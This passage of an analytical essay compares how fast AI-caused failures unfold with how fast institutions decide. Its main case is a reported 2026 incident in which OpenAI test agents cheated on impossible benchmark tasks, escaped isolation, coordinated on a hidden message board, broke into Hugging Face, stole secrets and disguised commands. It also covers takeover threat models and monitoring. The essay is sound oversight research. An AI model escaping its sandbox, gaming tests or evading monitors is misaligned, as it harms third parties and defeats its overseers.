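Work content and speed are probably correlated too. A failure that takes a lot of work is more likely to include stages that AI systems find difficult, and the overall speed ratio depends mostly on their slowest stages. A high $W$ would then come with a low $s$, and both would lengthen the failure. With a correlation of −0.5 between them, and the other inputs independent, the range is about 2,200-fold. Failures that take more work are also more likely to involve deliveries or cooperation from people,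 so $D$ should tend to rise with $W$.

Capability affects several inputs at once. A more capable system may find a method that takes less work, make fewer mistakes and coordinate its copies better. It may also be slower and more expensive to run, in which case a low $W$ would come with a low $s$ and a low $N$.

### Arguments that AI will outrun institutions

The most prominent recent statement of this view is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which the head of Anthropic gives two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei believes this is already starting and, if unrestrained, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other is the intrusion into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over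 the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Neither argument includes a duration that could go into the formula. The 6 to 12 months are his estimate of when a swarm might become capable of the attack, and he does not estimate how long the attack would take. He also doesn't say how much work it would involve, and we can't infer that from the cost of the damage, because a worm could do a great deal of damage with little work.

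His argument does apply directly to legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that passing laws can take time while AI is advancing very quickly, so he wants companies to set common standards in the meantime. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. But he also thinks governments are often slow for good reasons, because using their powers hastily is dangerous.

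Several of his proposals would shorten stages of the decision cycle. Prompt incident reporting would shorten the reporting stage, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten both noticing and reporting. He also proposes that governments be able to block a dangerous model before release, as aviation regulators can with an unsafe aircraft. This would move the decision ahead of the failure rather than make the decision faster, so it would work even in the fast case if the tests detect the danger.

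*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a more general argument, using a scenario in which the technological progress of the century after 1925 happens in a decade. If every event sped up tenfold, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide on his response to the Soviet ultimatum. But people wouldn't speed up, so for them it would be like living through the century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

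In the formula, $T$ shrinks while $C$ stays the same. If the paper's twentyfold yearly growth in AI's cognitive labour came entirely from more copies, the middle case would take 28 hours after one year of growth and about 6 hours after two, at $\lambda=0.5$. The emergency response would still take three days. A failure that is slightly too slow to finish before an institution responds today might therefore finish well before the response in a year. But a failure with a 30-day delay would still take at least 30 days, and the paper predicts less dramatic acceleration in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

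The argument also involves the number of urgent questions that arise at once, which a formula for one failure leaves out. If ten times as many arise each year, more of them have to share the same meetings. A board that could deal with any one of them in three days may not be able to deal with five in the same week.

### A deliberate delay

Institutions can add their own delays. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the delay could grow over time.

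A board that meets every 46 days has a 30% chance of meeting within a given 14-day wait, while a weekly cabinet would meet twice. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Amodei's offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks the driver should stop, whereas Amodei proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to perhaps 85. For the sake of argument, Häggström supposes that AI needs six more generations of models after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, which is enough for one or two regular board meetings but far too short to pass an ordinary law.

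The wait also applies only to research on improving future models, so it would lengthen a takeoff but add nothing to $D$ for a break-in by an existing model.

### Arguments from bottlenecks

The main opposing view is that society absorbs new technology slowly, however fast the technology improves. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and diffusion, meaning adoption across society. Narayanan's slides of the same title use coding as an example: the language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and early adoption begins when individuals create simple apps with it. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators limit how fast adoption can happen.

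*AI as Normal Technology* does not deny that AI could be important. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, though both were transformative. Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars review each other's work, describes the later stages as messy, full of friction and limited to human pace, so buying more chips cannot speed them up.

This is a strong argument about some failures. A disaster that requires AI to be running a country's hospitals or power stations can't happen until somebody has put AI in charge of them, and that may take decades. But slow diffusion only delays the first failure of this kind, and doesn't make it last any longer. Once a power company has handed control to AI agents, a fault in them can cause a failure without the technology spreading any further.

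Some failures can occur without diffusion, because an intruding agent can attack computers whose owners have never used AI. The argument from diffusion has little bearing on $D$ for these failures. Amodei's timeline of 6 to 12 months and Narayanan and Kapoor's timeline of decades are therefore less directly opposed than they look. Both concern when a kind of failure becomes possible, while the decision-cycle claim concerns how long the failure lasts.

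Their position matters more for policy. Jotwell reads them as arguing that safety laws against catastrophic harm would be premature, because laws written now would target the wrong problems. Waiting is reasonable if failures develop slowly enough for legislators to learn from them, but if a failure could be over in 5 days, legislators who wait to see what it looks like will be writing the law afterwards. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be right but doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

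The security experts who spoke to Sabin raise more specific bottlenecks, most of which correspond to a term in the formula. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thinks that taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies, which would make $W$ enormous. She also asks what "take over" would mean in practice, and $W$ has no definite value until that is settled. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thinks attackers wouldn't need the entire internet, since compromising a few widely used software providers would have global effects. That failure has a much smaller $W$ and could still cost billions.

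Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out that a swarm of AI agents needs models and chips, whereas an ordinary botnet runs on stolen machines at little cost. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off, and attackers who use an open model have to pay for the computing. Both constraints limit $N$. Using a commercial model also speeds up the response, because the provider's staff can close an account without asking a board.

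Cost seems to be a fairly weak constraint. At the list price of $9 an hour for a standard copy of GPT-6 Astra, 1,000 copies cost $9,000 an hour. At the speeds assumed above, they would cost $36,000 in the fast case, $1.1 million in the middle case and $15 million in the slow case. A government or a large criminal group could afford any of these. An agent spending from a stolen account would probably attract attention well before it had spent $15 million.

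Jack Nelson of the security company Ivanti makes the best case for a short duration. He argues that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. Agents that can fail on most targets and still cause disruption don't need to coordinate much, so $\lambda$ could be close to 1. This argument works for disruption, where any target will do, but less well for a plan that needs every step to succeed.

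Physical and social bottlenecks therefore weaken the claim considerably when the failure requires new equipment, slow experiments or the cooperation of particular people, but much less when it consists of breaking into existing systems and damaging them.

### When the clock starts

The formula treats a failure as one continuous piece of work. Many failures might consist of long, hidden preparation followed by a short final phase, in which case the answer depends on whether the measured time includes the preparation.

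Suppose 39,900 of the 40,000 hours of work go into quietly gaining access to computers, and the last 100 into destroying data. With the values from the middle case, the preparation takes 5.3 days and the destruction 19 minutes. If an analyst counts from the first stolen password, the failure lasts over 5 days and an emergency board meeting could interrupt it, but if the analyst counts from the first deleted file, it lasts 19 minutes, which is too short for any meeting to interrupt.

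For an institution, the useful starting point is the first moment at which someone could have noticed. If $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the time from the start of the preparation until someone does notice, the institution is in time if

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{report}}+t_{\text{convene}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}<T_{\text{preparation}}+T_{\text{final}}$$

Now suppose that noticing depends partly on luck, with a 2% chance of discovery on each day of preparation, again an illustrative figure. After discovery, the emergency response takes one more day and the scheduled response takes 28. The table gives the chance that each response finishes before the final phase begins.

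| Length of preparation | Emergency response | Scheduled response |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 70% | 48% |
| 6 days | 10% | 0% |

Here speed makes the failure more likely mainly by giving people fewer days to discover it. A system that prepares for 60 days runs a much greater risk of being discovered than one that finishes in 6, unless its preparations leave no trace. In that case, the extra 54 days don't help the institution, and only measures that take effect within the 19 minutes can.

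Better monitoring can matter more than faster meetings. Raising the daily chance of discovery from 2% to 10% would increase the share of six-day cases in which the emergency response is in time from 10% to 41%. Removing the one-day response time while leaving the chance of discovery at 2% would increase that share only to 11%.

The measurement could also start with a public warning, before any preparation. If a swarm attacked six months after Amodei published his warning, a board that meets every 46 days would have met about four times in between, even if the final phase took 19 minutes. The directors could have approved an automatic cut-off at those meetings, but only if they had taken the warning seriously enough to put it on the agenda.

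## What recorded incidents show about timing

OpenAI's test agents first misused one of the company's internal services in April 2026, 82 days before they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. They lost their access on 13 July, within two and a half days of the break-in. Few boards would have met in those two and a half days, but a board that meets every 46 days would have held at least one regular meeting, and probably two, between the first misuse and the break-in.

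### The course of the intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

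Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research. They found that some of the test's tasks had accidentally been made impossible, and that agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test was scored. The timeline below relies mostly on OpenAI's incident report and gives times in UTC.

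| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a stray file to an internal OpenAI service, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there for other agents, which grows into a message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an OpenAI team notices disallowed access at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
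| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
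| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their two investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
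| 18 August | OpenAI announces a wider training pause |

The length of the failure depends on which of these events mark its start and end.

| From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First stray file | OpenAI starts stopping the runs | 90 days |
| Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI starts stopping the runs | 11.7 days |
| First recovered action | Last recovered action | 4.5 days |
| First internal data from Hugging Face | Last recovered action | 2.4 days |
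| First command on a Hugging Face machine | Administrator-level access to several clusters of machines | Under 13 hours |

Hugging Face changed the duration it gave. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and that the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside its systems.

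### Who noticed, and when

The agents broke in on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut them off the following Monday. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that nobody connected them and that the alerts had too low a priority. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

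Hugging Face's intervention may have ended only the last part of the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had stopped by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. They don't know why so many stopped then. The agents took about 79 recorded actions an hour on 13 July, down from 320 an hour on 11 July.

OpenAI could have intervened earlier. The team that saw the disallowed internet access did so in late May. If it had then started the scheduled response described in the previous section, which takes 28 days from noticing a problem to a board decision, the board could have acted by 23 June, 18 days before the break-in. After the 27 June alert, the scheduled response would have been too late, but the one-day emergency response would have finished almost two weeks before the break-in.

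Those calculations assume that somebody recognised the problem as one for the board. On 27 June, OpenAI staff investigated and concluded that they didn't need to stop the test. By 5 July, about 40 days after the first observation, the leaders responsible for incident response, who could have ordered broader action, still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

A fast decision can also be too narrow. On 5 July, responders brought a rebuilt service online less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. They had fixed the weaknesses they knew about but did not stop the tests from resuming, and agents found another way onto the internet within 47 hours of the rebuild. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

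On 19 July, responders stopped the runs 5 hours 34 minutes after an alert. In that time, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems and took control of a machine. They completed an assigned challenge three minutes before the shutdown began.

Finding out who was responsible took longer than cutting off access. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI wrote to the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. By then, seven days had passed since Hugging Face cut off access, and only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source.

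### The later decisions

OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The announcement came 38 days after the break-in, but OpenAI must have decided on the pause earlier, so 38 days is an upper limit on the time it took to decide.

Government inquiries moved more slowly. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, but Senator Josh Hawley did not open an inquiry into OpenAI until September, about two months after the break-in. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an investigation of several AI developers. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so its timing does not show how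 quickly the agency responds to incidents.

### How fast the agents acted

Hugging Face published its own technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its account of the log, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions in around 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The average rate over those 107.8 hours was about 163 actions an hour.

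Dividing the same total by the two and a half days the agents spent inside Hugging Face gives about 290 actions an hour. This is too high, because they took about 4,900 of those actions on 9 and 10 July, before they got in. The daily counts that noze reports allow a better estimate.

| Period | Recorded actions | Hours | Actions per hour | Actions per hour for each of 700 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
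| Whole log | 17,613 | 107.8 | 163 | 0.23 |
| 11 July to the last action | 12,699 | 62.2 | 204 | 0.29 |
| 11 July only | 7,677 | 24 | 320 | 0.46 |

Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. By any of these figures, each agent averaged less than one recorded action an hour. A coding agent normally takes about 155 to 430 actions an hour, so one or two could have produced the entire log. If all 700 agents had worked at 155 actions an hour throughout 11 July, they would have taken 2.6 million actions, and Hugging Face's log for that day would contain about 0.3% of them.

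The agents weren't all active for the whole day, so the true share is probably higher, but the log must still omit most of what they did. Hugging Face reconstructed it largely from records on another company's computer, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. According to the extracts in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face matched these records with its own. An agent that worked inside OpenAI's environment, or reached Hugging Face by another route, might have left no trace in either set of records.

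On the message board, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or roughly 550 an hour. That is over three times the rate of actions in Hugging Face's log, even though it counts only communication. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes a separate record of 544 files and other objects that the agents stored in two public repositories. That record covers less than nine hours of the campaign, and only part of the activity during those hours.

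Hugging Face also reports that most of the logged actions achieved nothing, though together they uncovered a workable route. A skilled intruder who knew the route would have needed far fewer actions, so multiplying the action count by the time a person needs for one action would overestimate the work required for the break-in itself.

A parallel exponent can't be calculated from the log either, because no single agent did the same job for comparison. Together, the agents achieved things that Wijk and colleagues doubt even a long-running single agent of similar ability could have managed. But the agents also clashed and duplicated each other's work, and one coordinating agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

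### Limits of the independent investigation

OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the events in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's handling of the incident. They therefore could not check how quickly OpenAI noticed and responded, and the times for those stages come from OpenAI.

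The three investigators spent six days at the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and their reconstructed timestamps may be slightly wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised commands it ran, although only on a small scale.

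OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they mark in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They were also aware that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their findings, which are strongest on what the agents did and why.

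### Three other clocks

Another incident that summer took much longer to reach the authorities. An AI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June 2026. The government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Those dates don't show when the developer noticed the access, so most of the delay could have come before or after that point. The delay was over five times the 15 days that California allows for reporting most critical incidents, though that deadline runs from discovery.

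Automated trading incidents have more precise timing records. The programs in the next two cases followed simple rules and did not use language models, but they could act far faster than people could intervene.

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Heavy trading therefore made it sell faster, even when other firms' programs were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth.

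At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Its price steadied and soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for longer, but most were back near their earlier prices by 3:00. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60% above or below their pre-crash levels. The SEC approved automatic pauses for individual shares on 10 June, 35 days after the crash.

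Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million from a software failure that lasted 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had not copied new software to one of eight servers, and an old function on that server started sending orders without stopping. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. At that rate, it made as many trades in 12 seconds as there are actions in Hugging Face's log.

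Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails about the error between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening 89 minutes later. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the technical team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse.

The table counts each delay from the start of the failure. For Hugging Face, that means the first internal data the agents obtained.

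| Case | Duration of the failure | Time to notice | Time to an institutional decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, as Hugging Face experienced it | 2.4 days | At most 2.4 days | At most 2.4 days to cut off access |
| The same intrusion, as OpenAI experienced it | 2.4 days | 8.3 days | 8.5 days to start stopping the runs, 14 days to stop using the model, at most 38 days to pause other training |
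| Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | At least 84 days for any government decision |
| Flash crash | 13 minutes to the lowest futures price, 28 minutes until most shares recovered | 13 minutes, by an automatic rule | A few hours to cancel trades, 35 days to approve new pauses |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Warnings began 89 minutes before trading | 45 minutes to stop the system, 441 days to the SEC's order |

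### Machine speed or late detection

One can separate the two causes by asking whether the response would have been in time if either the speed or the delay had been different.

If Hugging Face's attackers had worked at a tenth of their speed, they would have needed up to 5.4 days to get from their first command to administrator-level access. Hugging Face cut them off after 46 hours, when they would have been about a third of the way there. A slower attack might have produced fewer signals and escaped notice for longer, but speed plausibly let the attackers gain that access before they were cut off. Noticing the attack within an hour and cutting off access at once would also have stopped them in time.

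The slower attack would have made no difference for OpenAI, because the agents would still have gained the same access by 17 July, two days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Acting fully on the signals from May and June could have prevented the intrusion even at its actual speed.

Speed mattered even less in the Medicare case. If the agent got in within an hour, an agent 100 times slower would have needed about four days, and the government would still have heard nothing for another 80 days.

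The flash crash depended much more on machine speed. The fund company involved had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand. No committee could have met during the 13-minute fall in the futures price, however quickly somebody noticed. The exchange's pause in trading worked because people had written the rule for it beforehand.

At Knight Capital, a system running at a tenth of the speed would have lost perhaps $46 million in the same 45 minutes. But staff could have prevented the whole loss by reading the emails before the market opened. They had 89 minutes, which is plenty of time for a duty engineer with clear authority to act but too little for a board.

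Late detection and reporting therefore explain more of the delay in the AI incidents, while machine speed explains more of it in the trading incidents. This fits the work involved, because the trading programs repeated one simple action thousands of times, whereas the agents had to search for a way in and many of their attempts failed.

### Which failures get recorded

These cases are a poor sample of AI failures. An engineer who stops a misbehaving agent after ten minutes rarely writes a public report about it, so the published record makes institutions look slower than they usually are. The record also omits failures that nobody has discovered, which makes institutions look faster, because the time taken to notice those failures is still growing. The two trading failures are included because regulators could time them to the minute or second, so they don't show how often failures happen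 that fast.

Hindsight also makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. The alert of 27 June seems decisive because an intrusion followed two weeks later. Judging the decision to continue the test requires knowing how many similar alerts were harmless and how much work OpenAI would have lost by stopping for each one.

None of the failures was a catastrophe. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets, and the stock market recovered the same afternoon. People might notice a more destructive failure sooner, since missing data is more obvious than copied data, but it could also do its damage before anyone reacted. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the technical timeline, as saying the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. An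 agent that ran such commands for real would have had 46 hours before Hugging Face cut it off.
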